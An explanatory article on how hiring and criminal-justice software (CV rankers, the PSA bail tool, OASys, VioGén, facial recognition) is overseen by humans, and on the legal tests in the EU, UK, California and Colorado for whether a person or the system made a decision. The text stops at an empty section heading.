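# Human oversight of automated decisions in hiring and criminal justice: what affected people can monitor and contest

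## How automated systems are used in hiring and criminal justice, and who is meant to watch them

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people can monitor the software an organisation uses to make decisions about others, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Employers use such software to sort job applications. Courts, prisons and police forces use it to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend or miss a court date, and to identify faces in video. Some of these systems run on large language models, while others add up points from a one-page checklist. Lawmakers have mostly allowed them and required a human to oversee them. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, classifies recruitment and much of law enforcement and justice as "high-risk", which brings stricter duties, including human oversight.

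### What the systems produce

These systems produce four forms of output. A *score* is a number or category for one person, such as 82 out of 100 for fit with a job, or "high" for the risk of reoffending. A *ranking* puts people in order, so a person's place depends on who else applied. A *threshold* turns a score or an answer into a pass or a fail. An *identity match* links a picture of an unknown person to stored pictures of known people.

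Hiring systems often assess an application in several steps. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the usual sequence in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). Software searches each application for certain words, skills or qualifications, gives it a score or rank, and sends the top applications to a hiring manager. An application that scores below the threshold may go no further, and a recruiter may never open it.

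*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) breaks the newer systems into stages. The software extracts structured information from the CV and the job description, then turns both into lists of numbers that it can compare. It scores each applicant by how similar the two lists are, or gets a rating directly from a large language model, and uses the scores to rank applicants and produce a shortlist. Human-resources staff make the final choice, but they choose from this shortlist.

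Employers automate other steps too. More than 30 employers spoke to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026, and the ICO's *Key findings* describes software that scores games, psychometric tests and interview transcripts, and software that predicts an applicant's personality type from language and tone in a video interview. Some employers open with "kill questions", yes-or-no items such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK, where one wrong answer ends the application. Automation appeals to employers that receive many applications. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places, and gives everyone who meets the basic requirements a personality assessment.

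Automated systems in criminal justice mostly produce scores. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American bail tool, is unusually open because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts use it, publishes the full scoring method in *How the PSA Works*. The PSA uses nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six more about past convictions, missed court dates and sentences to incarceration. None concerns employment, housing or family. Each factor adds fixed points towards one or more of three outcomes: missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The totals for missing court and for a new arrest each become a score from 1 to 6, and the total for violence becomes a flag that is present or absent. Each locality also writes its own release conditions matrix, which pairs scores with conditions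 of release. Software such as the *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores and prepares a report. The judge makes the decision after weighing the report with everything else.

People are also scored after conviction. The Prison Reform Trust, a British charity, describes the use of algorithmic tools at almost every stage of the criminal justice system in England and Wales, including sentencing and the choice of a prisoner's security category. One of them, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), influences decisions on imprisonment and parole, according to the civil liberties group Statewatch. In the United States, *Risk Assessment Landscape*, from the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, maps such tools from pretrial release through prison to parole and probation.

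Spanish police also assess the risk to victims of gender-based violence, using an Interior Ministry system called VioGén, and the risk level determines how closely they follow up and protect each victim (Ministerio del Interior, *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género*, 2025).

Police use facial recognition to find suspects. In a retrospective search, an operator submits an image, such as a security camera still, and the software lists the most similar faces in past arrest photos. The operator checks the list for a true match and passes it to an investigator. Live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera and alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist.

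### How widely organisations use them

Estimates of AI adoption in hiring depend heavily on which uses are counted. SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of 1,908 respondents (the method note gives 1,722), 27% said their organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% said they used it somewhere in human resources. The human-resources figure was 60% in organisations with at least 5,000 employees, so people who apply to large companies probably encounter these systems more often than the average suggests. But AI in recruiting includes scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, tasks in which the software does not assess applicants.

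*Humanless Resources*, by the campaign group Privacy International, repeats a much higher figure from a World Economic Forum article: 90% of employers use automated systems to prioritise, rank or deselect candidates. That would include old keyword filters, so it is a poor measure of AI use. In the EU, 20.0% of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to the European Data Portal, so the share using it to recruit cannot be higher. The direction of change is clearer than the current level of use. In a survey cited by the ICO, 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

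In criminal justice, the numbers for individual systems are firmer, but there is no good total. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, an advocacy project, found 11 entire US states and 178 further counties using one of the common national bail tools, but its count is undated. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) traces the PSA's spread in New Mexico from one county in 2017 to 12 of 13 judicial districts. For England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice (2025), answering a *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, counted 476,474 completed OASys assessments in a year, or about 1,300 a day, though one person may have several. *Extremadura registra 3.046 casos activos por violencia de género* (Región Digital, 2026) reports 106,553 active VioGén cases in early December 2026, including 89,479 at low risk and 22 at extreme risk.

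UK police run more than 25,000 retrospective face searches a month, according to the government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). They search a database of about 19 million custody images, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of laboratory tests of the search software. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition as of March 2026.

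### Who stands where

The *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market. It has the design and the test results, though perhaps not all of them. Punzi and colleagues warn that a provider who builds on another company's language model may struggle to get the technical information it needs, and that everyone further down the chain then lacks whatever the provider could not get.

The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, court or police force. It holds the outputs for everyone the system has processed and, if it keeps the records, can compare them with what happened later. The *reviewer* works for the deployer and can follow or reject the output. Recruiters, judges and the operators who check face matches are all reviewers. They see the individual case and the output, but often have little information about how the system produced it. When Privacy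 International tested two hiring platforms in early 2026, it found little to no explanation of how they turned a CV into a number.

The *affected person* is the applicant, defendant, prisoner or suspect whom the decision concerns, and may see only the decision. Liberty Investigates, a British newsroom, describes one case in *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury. He complained, and only then learned that a facial recognition system had flagged him as a possible suspect.

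### Errors, and why many stay hidden

A *false positive* occurs when a system flags someone who lacks the trait it is looking for, and a *false negative* occurs when it misses someone who has it. According to test figures in the police factsheet, live facial recognition software has an 89% chance of identifying a person on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging someone when the list holds 10,000 images. If 60,000 people walked past a camera and 20 of them were on the list, the software would find about 18 of the 20, miss two, and wrongly flag up to ten others. In that worst case, roughly a third of the alerts would be wrong. The government says false alerts have been far rarer in practice.

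The kind of error that causes harm depends on how the system is used. In hiring, a false negative is a rejected applicant who could have done the job. In VioGén, it is a low risk level for a victim who is then attacked. For a defendant, the danger is a false positive, a high risk score for someone who would have returned to court.

Many of these errors are never discovered because employers can't see how rejected applicants would have performed, and courts can't see whether jailed defendants would have returned. This is called the *selective labels* problem. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues could test the PSA only on defendants whom judges had released. Among them, 90% of the lowest-risk group appeared in court, compared with 48.5% of the highest-risk group, so the score does distinguish between groups. But a judge who jailed everyone in the highest-risk group would never learn which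 of them would have appeared.

Reviewers are supposed to catch such errors case by case. They *override* a system when they depart from its recommendation, and the override rate is the share of cases in which they do so. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants, makes reviewers less likely to override, as does caution. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some reviewers fear the consequences of overruling a system that later proves correct, and others feel unqualified to challenge it.

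### Three abilities under one word

"Oversight" runs together three abilities that an organisation can have separately.

*Monitoring one decision* means checking a single output before it takes effect, as when a recruiter rereads a low-scoring CV. The EDPS is mainly concerned with this kind of monitoring. It defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, and it focuses on the moment when intervention can still prevent harm.

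*Monitoring a system over many decisions* means looking for patterns that no single case can reveal. A recruiter who reads one rejected application from a 58-year-old cannot tell whether the software marks down older people, but comparing several thousand results by age can show whether it does. This comparison requires data on the whole applicant pool, which outsiders rarely have.

*Contesting a result* means challenging it before someone with the power to change it. The affected person has to start the challenge, and few people do so if they have never heard of the system.

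Many of the employers who spoke to the ICO had standard procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, but only a few regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* also reports that many were probably letting software reject people without any meaningful human involvement. That finding depends on a legal test of what counts as involvement.

### An applicant and a defendant

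Two hypothetical cases illustrate these terms. In the first, an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job. Its system scores each CV against the job description, ranks the applicants and shows a recruiter the top 100.

The recruiter sees the names, scores and CVs of the top 100 candidates, but the other 900 do not appear on the screen. Even a recruiter who reads every CV closely can therefore catch only false positives, the weak candidates who ranked too high. Nobody looks at a strong candidate in place 101, who is a false negative and may have missed place 100 by luck. Privacy International set up ten identical job listings on each of the two platforms it tested and applied to each listing with an identical CV. The scores varied on both platforms, and on one, Talenteria, they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

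The applicant ranked 101st sees the advertisement, a rejection email and perhaps a privacy notice that mentions automated tools in general terms. They do not see their score, their rank or the cut-off at 100, and they are not told that no person read their CV.

In the second case, a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and the file includes a risk score of 7 out of 10. (This tool uses a ten-point scale, while the PSA's stops at 6.) The judge has one advantage over the recruiter, because every defendant comes before the court, whatever the score. The judge also sees the charge, the criminal record, the arguments of both sides and perhaps the factors behind the score. A 7 places the defendant in a group, and does not mean a 70% chance of anything. To interpret it, the judge would need to know how often earlier defendants in that group missed court or were arrested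 again.

The defendant hears the decision and any reasons the judge gives, but might not see the score. How far a defence lawyer can check the score depends on the tool. The lawyer can recalculate a PSA score from its nine factors and published points, and notice a conviction that belongs to somebody else. Other tools are closed to this kind of check. The Ministry of Justice refused to release the manual for OASys, arguing that people who knew the exact criteria might adapt their answers to get lower scores. Mapping Pretrial Injustice reports that in many American jurisdictions, people affected by bail decisions have little clarity about how the tools affect them. Even a lawyer who can check every point in one client's score normally can't see other defendants' scores, which are needed to show that the tool treats some groups worse than others.

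## Judging whether a human or the system made the decision

Applicants rejected by software often have stronger legal rights than those rejected by a recruiter. Depending on where they live, they may have a right to notice, an explanation or a new decision by a person, and in the EU the rejection itself may be unlawful. Most of these protections do not apply if the employer can show that a human made the decision, although the EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems either way.

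The software made the decision if a wrong answer to a screening question triggered an instant rejection, and a human made it if the recruiter never looked at the system's score. It is harder to tell when a recruiter sees a score of 41, glances at the CV for a few seconds and clicks "reject". Under EU, UK and Californian law, whether the human or the system made that decision depends on what the recruiter did, while in Colorado it depends on whether the score affected the result.

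### Article 22(1) of the GDPR, element by element

The European test comes from Article 22(1) of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. It gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling counts as automated processing. The right therefore doesn't apply if a human had a real part in the decision.

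The EU Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly, and a rejection email plainly reports one. It is less obvious that anyone decided anything about an applicant whom software ranked 101st and nobody reviewed. The employer might say it filled the job before reaching that person, but the application still ends there.

Automated processing need not involve AI. In its 2018 guidelines on Article 22, the Article 29 Working Party, a former group of the EU's national data protection authorities, gave the example of a speeding fine issued purely on camera evidence. A kill question, which automatically rejects applicants who give a certain answer, therefore also counts as automated processing. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, such as to predict their performance at work, so scoring how well a person's CV fits a job is profiling.

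People rarely dispute that hiring decisions have a significant effect. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the article covers, and the guidelines count the denial of a job opportunity as a significant effect.

The last and hardest element is "solely". The working party said that a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result. An employer therefore can't escape the article by having someone click "confirm" on every rejection. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The working party also told organisations to record the extent of human involvement and the stage at which it occurs.

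These guidelines are persuasive but do not bind courts. They set no minimum review time, so people cannot tell from them whether 30 seconds with a CV is enough.

A decision that meets every element is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the affected person has explicitly consented. The person does not have to object first. To illustrate the contract exception, the working party described an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one popular job and may need fully automated sifting to arrive at a shortlist. The working party assumed that the sift is itself a solely automated decision, even though people will later choose from the shortlist.

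In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that an employer could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. This would make automated sifting easier to justify but would not change the meaning of "solely". The rewording becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council both adopt it, and every ruling described here is based on the original wording.

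### When producing the score is the decision

Outside providers often supply hiring software, and they can argue that they only provide a number and the employer decides. The EU Court of Justice addressed that argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it was the bank that refused the loan.

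The Court disagreed, holding that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because they could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

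The ruling concerned credit scores, so applying it to hiring is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because little in the reasoning depends on the subject being credit. However, SCHUFA scored people for its own business, while a provider of recruitment software may process applications only on the employer's instructions. In that case, data protection law holds the employer responsible for the scoring too, and the employer cannot shift that responsibility to the provider.

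The more useful lesson for hiring is that whether a human or the system made the decision depends on how much weight the human gives the score, not just on whether a human took part. "Draws strongly" has no numerical definition, but one indication is how often the outcome follows the score. Suppose an employer fills 50 jobs, each from a ranked shortlist of 100, and hires the top-ranked person 45 times. If rank played no part and was unrelated to merit, that person would get the job about once in 100 hires.

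Such a pattern is strong evidence that the ranking affects the recruiter's choice, but not proof. A good ranking would put the best candidate first, and a careful recruiter who ignored it might often pick the same person. Determining whether the recruiter followed the ranking or judged independently requires knowing what the recruiter looked at.

### Uber and Ola

Dutch courts and regulators have gone furthest in examining what people inside a company did. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a group of cases brought by drivers against Uber and Ola, whose apps assign rides. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that specialist staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that human involvement in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

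In the Ola case, the appeal court ordered the company to explain how it used fraud probability scores and profiles of drivers' earnings in automated decisions. Like the SCHUFA judgment, that order covered the scores behind the final decision.

The lower court and the appeal court heard about the same review team. The appeal court expected Uber to support its account with evidence. A company that keeps no record of its reviews would struggle to do that, even if the reviews were genuine.

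In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about those decisions. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, reported the fine that October in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to the notice, Uber's system temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and permanently deactivated them when low reviews persisted. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were blocked.

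The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The events dated from 2018 to 2022, so the most recent were about four years old when the fine became public. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

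All of these cases concern platform work, not recruitment. Drivers were probably better placed than job applicants to bring them, because a driver whose account stops working knows at once that something has happened and can compare experiences with colleagues. A rejected applicant receives an email that looks the same whether a person or a program made the decision.

The cases also don't establish how much genuine human review an employer needs. The authority imposed the fine for decisions it considered fully automated, and the appeal court dealt with human review that Uber could not show to be real.

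### The British and Californian tests

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

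Under the ICO's guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. This test is close to the one in the EU guidelines, and the two should usually give the same result.

The EU and UK tests for whether a decision is solely automated differ less than the consequences of meeting them. In the EU, an employer can make a solely automated rejection only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. In the UK, an employer can generally make one if it provides safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health information. British employers therefore have less to lose by admitting that software made the decision. But the ICO found that many of them were probably automating rejections without realising it, which suggests they had not considered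 whether a human or the software was deciding.

California breaks human involvement into parts. Its rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and they cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, sets out:

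- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A reviewer who fails any one of these conditions is not involved in the legal sense. Even a recruiter with full authority who reads every CV may fail the condition about interpretation. On a platform as opaque as the two that Privacy International tested, that recruiter may be unable to explain the difference between a score of 82 and a score of 74. If they rely on the score anyway, it is doubtful that they know how to interpret it.

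The California rules don't apply to many employers. They cover a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's law has no such size limits and also applies to nonprofits.

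### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on the same day as California's rules, sets a lower threshold. Its duties arise when an automated output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as employment. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. The law may still apply when a human carefully makes the final decision.

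It is hard for an outsider to prove that a system influenced a hiring decision, because the influence happens in the recruiter's head. Colorado's attorney general addressed this in rules adopted on 19 November 2026 (4 CCR 904-6). *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, Colorado presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer needs evidence to rebut the presumption.

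Evidence that a human made the decision should show that the person independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output. It should also show that they had enough time and authority to do so, and the expertise to understand the subject. It also helps if the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips as saying that having a human make the final call is not enough by itself.

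In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

The rebuttal does not quite match the presumption, because evidence that the manager did independent work does not show that the score had no influence. A manager can read every work sample and still be swayed by a score of 82. In practice, Colorado's rules are therefore closer to the European question of whether a human really decided than the words "materially influence" suggest, and the main difference is in cases where nobody kept a record.

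The statute excludes software used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. An employer that replaced its scores with AI-written summaries of each CV might therefore fall outside the law, even though a summary that omits a candidate's best qualification can do as much damage as a low score.

### Objections, and a pause in enforcement

Business groups objected to the presumption while the attorney general was still drafting it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft confused correlation with causation. That draft applied the presumption when a reviewer had seen an output and the decision was consistent with it. The presumption would therefore cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool,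 which would happen more often with more accurate tools. Crenshaw argued that employers would have less reason to pay for human review.

The point about agreement is right, and it applies to any attempt to infer reliance from outcomes, including the example of 45 hires out of 50. But the presumption in the adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, applies once the employer has reviewed the output, and inconsistency with the output is now one piece of evidence for the employer. This makes the presumption broader and weakens the complaint that it falls on accurate tools, since a reviewer who disagrees with the tool also has to rebut the presumption.

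The argument about incentives is less convincing. An employer avoids the presumption by giving reviewers time and other information, so employers benefit from real review as long as someone documents it. Only the employer has access to the evidence, since a rejected applicant can't find out how long a recruiter spent on their CV. The presumption also determines only whether the law applies, not whether the employer discriminated against anyone. The cost of keeping records is a fairer complaint, and Crenshaw points out that the state had published no figures on it.

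CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected that the threshold was significantly lower than California's. It asked the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a human keeps full authority over the decision. The adopted rules treat authority as only one part of a rebuttal. That seems better, because a recruiter can have full power to override a ranking and never use it.

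Businesses also wanted more time. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office replied that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapted. Crenshaw answered that such a statement does not bind the office later and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. By contrast, the privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations urged the state to strengthen its rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing in October.

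For now, nobody can enforce the law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's earlier AI act, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April with the parties' agreement, bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any law passed in the same session to replace the earlier act, which includes Senate Bill 26-189.

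xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its request. Counting from 19 November, that would be 17 December, but Staney describes the rules as adopted and not yet final, so the deadline may be later. Staney also reports that enforcement was still on hold in early December.

The order permanently protects employers from penalties for what they do during the pause. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, for example, the attorney general could not later pursue a violation from January. Applicants could not sue under the law either, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The duties still begin on 1 January, but for a while they may depend on employers' willingness to comply.

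### The ranked applicants under each test

The employer from the earlier example has 1,000 applicants, and its system shows a recruiter the top 100. We assume the employer is large enough for California's rules to apply. The table compares three rejected applicants.

| Test | Ranked 40th: recruiter reads the CV and interviews the applicant | Ranked 40th: recruiter looks only at the score | Ranked 101st: nobody opens the application |
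|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22(1) | Human decision | Probably solely automated | Very probably solely automated |
| UK: meaningful human involvement | Human decision | Probably solely automated | Very probably solely automated |
| California: human involvement | Human decision, if the recruiter can interpret the score | Covered, because the recruiter ignored other relevant information | Very probably covered |
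| Colorado: material influence | Presumed, but the employer can rebut it with evidence | Presumed, with nothing to rebut it | Very probably covered, though perhaps not through the presumption |

For the applicant who got an interview, the tests differ mainly in how they handle proof. If the recruiter kept notes, the employer can probably show in all four places that a human decided. If there are no notes, Colorado's presumption stands and its law applies. A European employer must also be able to show that it complies, as Uber had to, but the applicant must first suspect a violation and persuade a regulator or a court to investigate.

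The answer could be different in California than in the other three. If the recruiter gave weight to the score without understanding it, California's rules may cover the applicant despite the interview. An EU or UK regulator would more likely count the interview as real human involvement and treat the recruiter's poor understanding of the score as a weakness in the review.

The applicant whom the recruiter rejected after looking only at the score has a good case everywhere, but may never be able to make it. From outside, the two applicants in 40th place look alike because both applied and received a rejection. Even inside the company, the system might record only that the same recruiter clicked the same button. The time the recruiter spent on applications can help distinguish the two cases. A recruiter who clears 100 applications in an hour has spent an average of 36 seconds on each, including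 the ones they stopped to read.

The applicant in 101st place seems to have the simplest case, since no human looked at the application. The employer could argue that the whole competition was one decision, made by the recruiter who chose someone from the shortlist, but the working party's example of sifting tens of thousands of applications treats the sift as a decision in its own right. The employer could also use that example to argue that the automated sift was necessary, but it received only 1,000 applications, which a team could read.

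The employer can also argue that a human chose to stop at 100. According to Crenshaw, who also wanted fixed "if-then" rules left out of the law entirely, Colorado's October draft accepted a consistently applied hard cut-off as a ground for rebutting the presumption. That argument works better for a kill question that rejects applicants without the right to work, because a person chose both the criterion and the consequence. A limit of 100 only sets how many applicants go through; which ones go through depends on the ranking, and no human took part in that for the 900 who were left out.

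Colorado's presumption applies when the employer reviews the output. Read literally, it helps the applicants whose scores the recruiter saw but not the applicant in place 101, whose score the recruiter never saw. This odd gap should rarely matter, because the statute names ranking and constraining as ways in which an output affects a decision, and a ranking that kept someone off the recruiter's screen did both. But the applicant or the attorney general might then have to prove that the output affected the decision without the presumption's help.

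Few of these rules apply to the defendant with a risk score of 7. In the EU, the work of police and criminal courts falls under a directive separate from the GDPR, with its own rule on automated decisions. The UK also has separate provisions for this work. California's rules apply to businesses, and Colorado's statute lists areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care, but not criminal justice.

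## Setting up oversight: what the rules require of the organisation

The legal tests for whether a human made a decision apply once the decision is finished. The EU AI Act requires organisations to prepare people beforehand to oversee high-risk systems. It divides this work between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which chooses and trains the reviewers. None of these duties is binding yet, and those for recruitment, law enforcement and justice begin on 2 December 2027.

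### What the provider must build

Article 14 covers human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its text as amended to July 2026. The basic duty is in paragraph 1, which requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use.

Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter treating a rough ranking as a final decision. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so it is not a substitute for meeting them.

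Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a hiring platform could automatically show recruiters a random sample of low-ranked CVs, or the provider could instruct employers to pull such a sample themselves every week. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

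Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

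Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check for biometric identification, which EU or national law can waive for police.

The five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that its product does not need all of them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also finds the list uneven, because a stop button is a concrete requirement but understanding a system's limitations is a vague one. The paper points out that the list covers the system's output but never mentions its input. This gap matters in hiring, where software first extracts information from each CV. If the software misreads ten years of experience as one, a recruiter could interpret the resulting score correctly and still wrongly reject the candidate.

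### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, such as employers, courts and police forces. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. The Act sets no minimum training hours or maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. An employer could train a recruiter well and then give them 100 applications an hour to review. The Act does not specify whether that recruiter has the necessary support, though a court might decide that they do not.

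The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the regulator and the provider or distributor. Police forces do not have to include sensitive operational data in what they report. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

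Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control them. Those logs could help show whether a recruiter opened a CV before rejecting it, but only if the system records when people open CVs. Six months is also short for an applicant who hears about the software long after the rejection.

Some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Public bodies include police forces, courts, and a city council hiring staff. The European Commission's *Recital 96* includes the administration of justice among public services, so a company that runs a prison probably has to do the assessment too. An ordinary private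 employer does not have to do it, although data protection law may require a separate assessment.

In the assessment, the deployer describes how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they face. It also describes its human oversight measures and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the regulator. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* treats these requirements as a minimum that national authorities may exceed for public bodies.

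Article 27 requires a description of the oversight but no evidence that it works. A police force could meet this requirement by describing its review procedure accurately, without knowing whether the reviewers ever catch an error.

### The duty to be aware of automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act because it requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. A provider may conclude that an on-screen warning is enough.

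The duty to address automation bias also falls only on the provider, when the deployer should share it. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the bias also depends on workload, task complexity and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions, which are largely up to the deployer. Article 26, which covers deployers, doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the duty into its requirements for training and support.

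Enforcement would be difficult either way, because one bad decision rarely proves that the reviewer relied too heavily on the software. Often nobody knows what the unbiased result would have been. In one example, a provider counts a result as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, yet an overseer could reasonably think the numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

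Laux and Ruschemeier would rely on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 to require measures that actually reduce automation bias. This is the better reading, since a recruiter who knows about the bias but still follows every score is not providing effective oversight. But measures such as constant warnings could push reviewers to reject good recommendations, and an applicant who had earned a place on the shortlist would lose it.

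### When the duties begin

The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, law enforcement and justice. According to slides from the Council of the EU on the proposed delay, no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

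The Act applies to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date, a rule reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The law firm Cooley interprets this as an exemption for a whole type and model. On that reading, a provider that lawfully put a CV-ranking product on the market in November 2027 could still sell it to new customers in 2029, and their applicants would not benefit from Article 14. The exemption would end if the design changed significantly. Replacing the language model inside the product may well count as such a change, while a product that uses a fixed scoring formula could stay exempt for many years.

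For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The sentence setting that date is in a paragraph about systems already on the market, so the more natural reading is that a police force that buys a newly launched system in 2028 must comply from the start. Cooley, however, presents 2030 as the deadline for all systems intended for public authorities.

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes them as a major obstacle. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. In July 2026, providers still had no complete official benchmark for high-risk systems, including for oversight. Sterz and colleagues warn that courts could rule that oversight is ineffective even if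 it follows a standard, because the Act never defines "effective".

### Canada, the Council of Europe and US agencies

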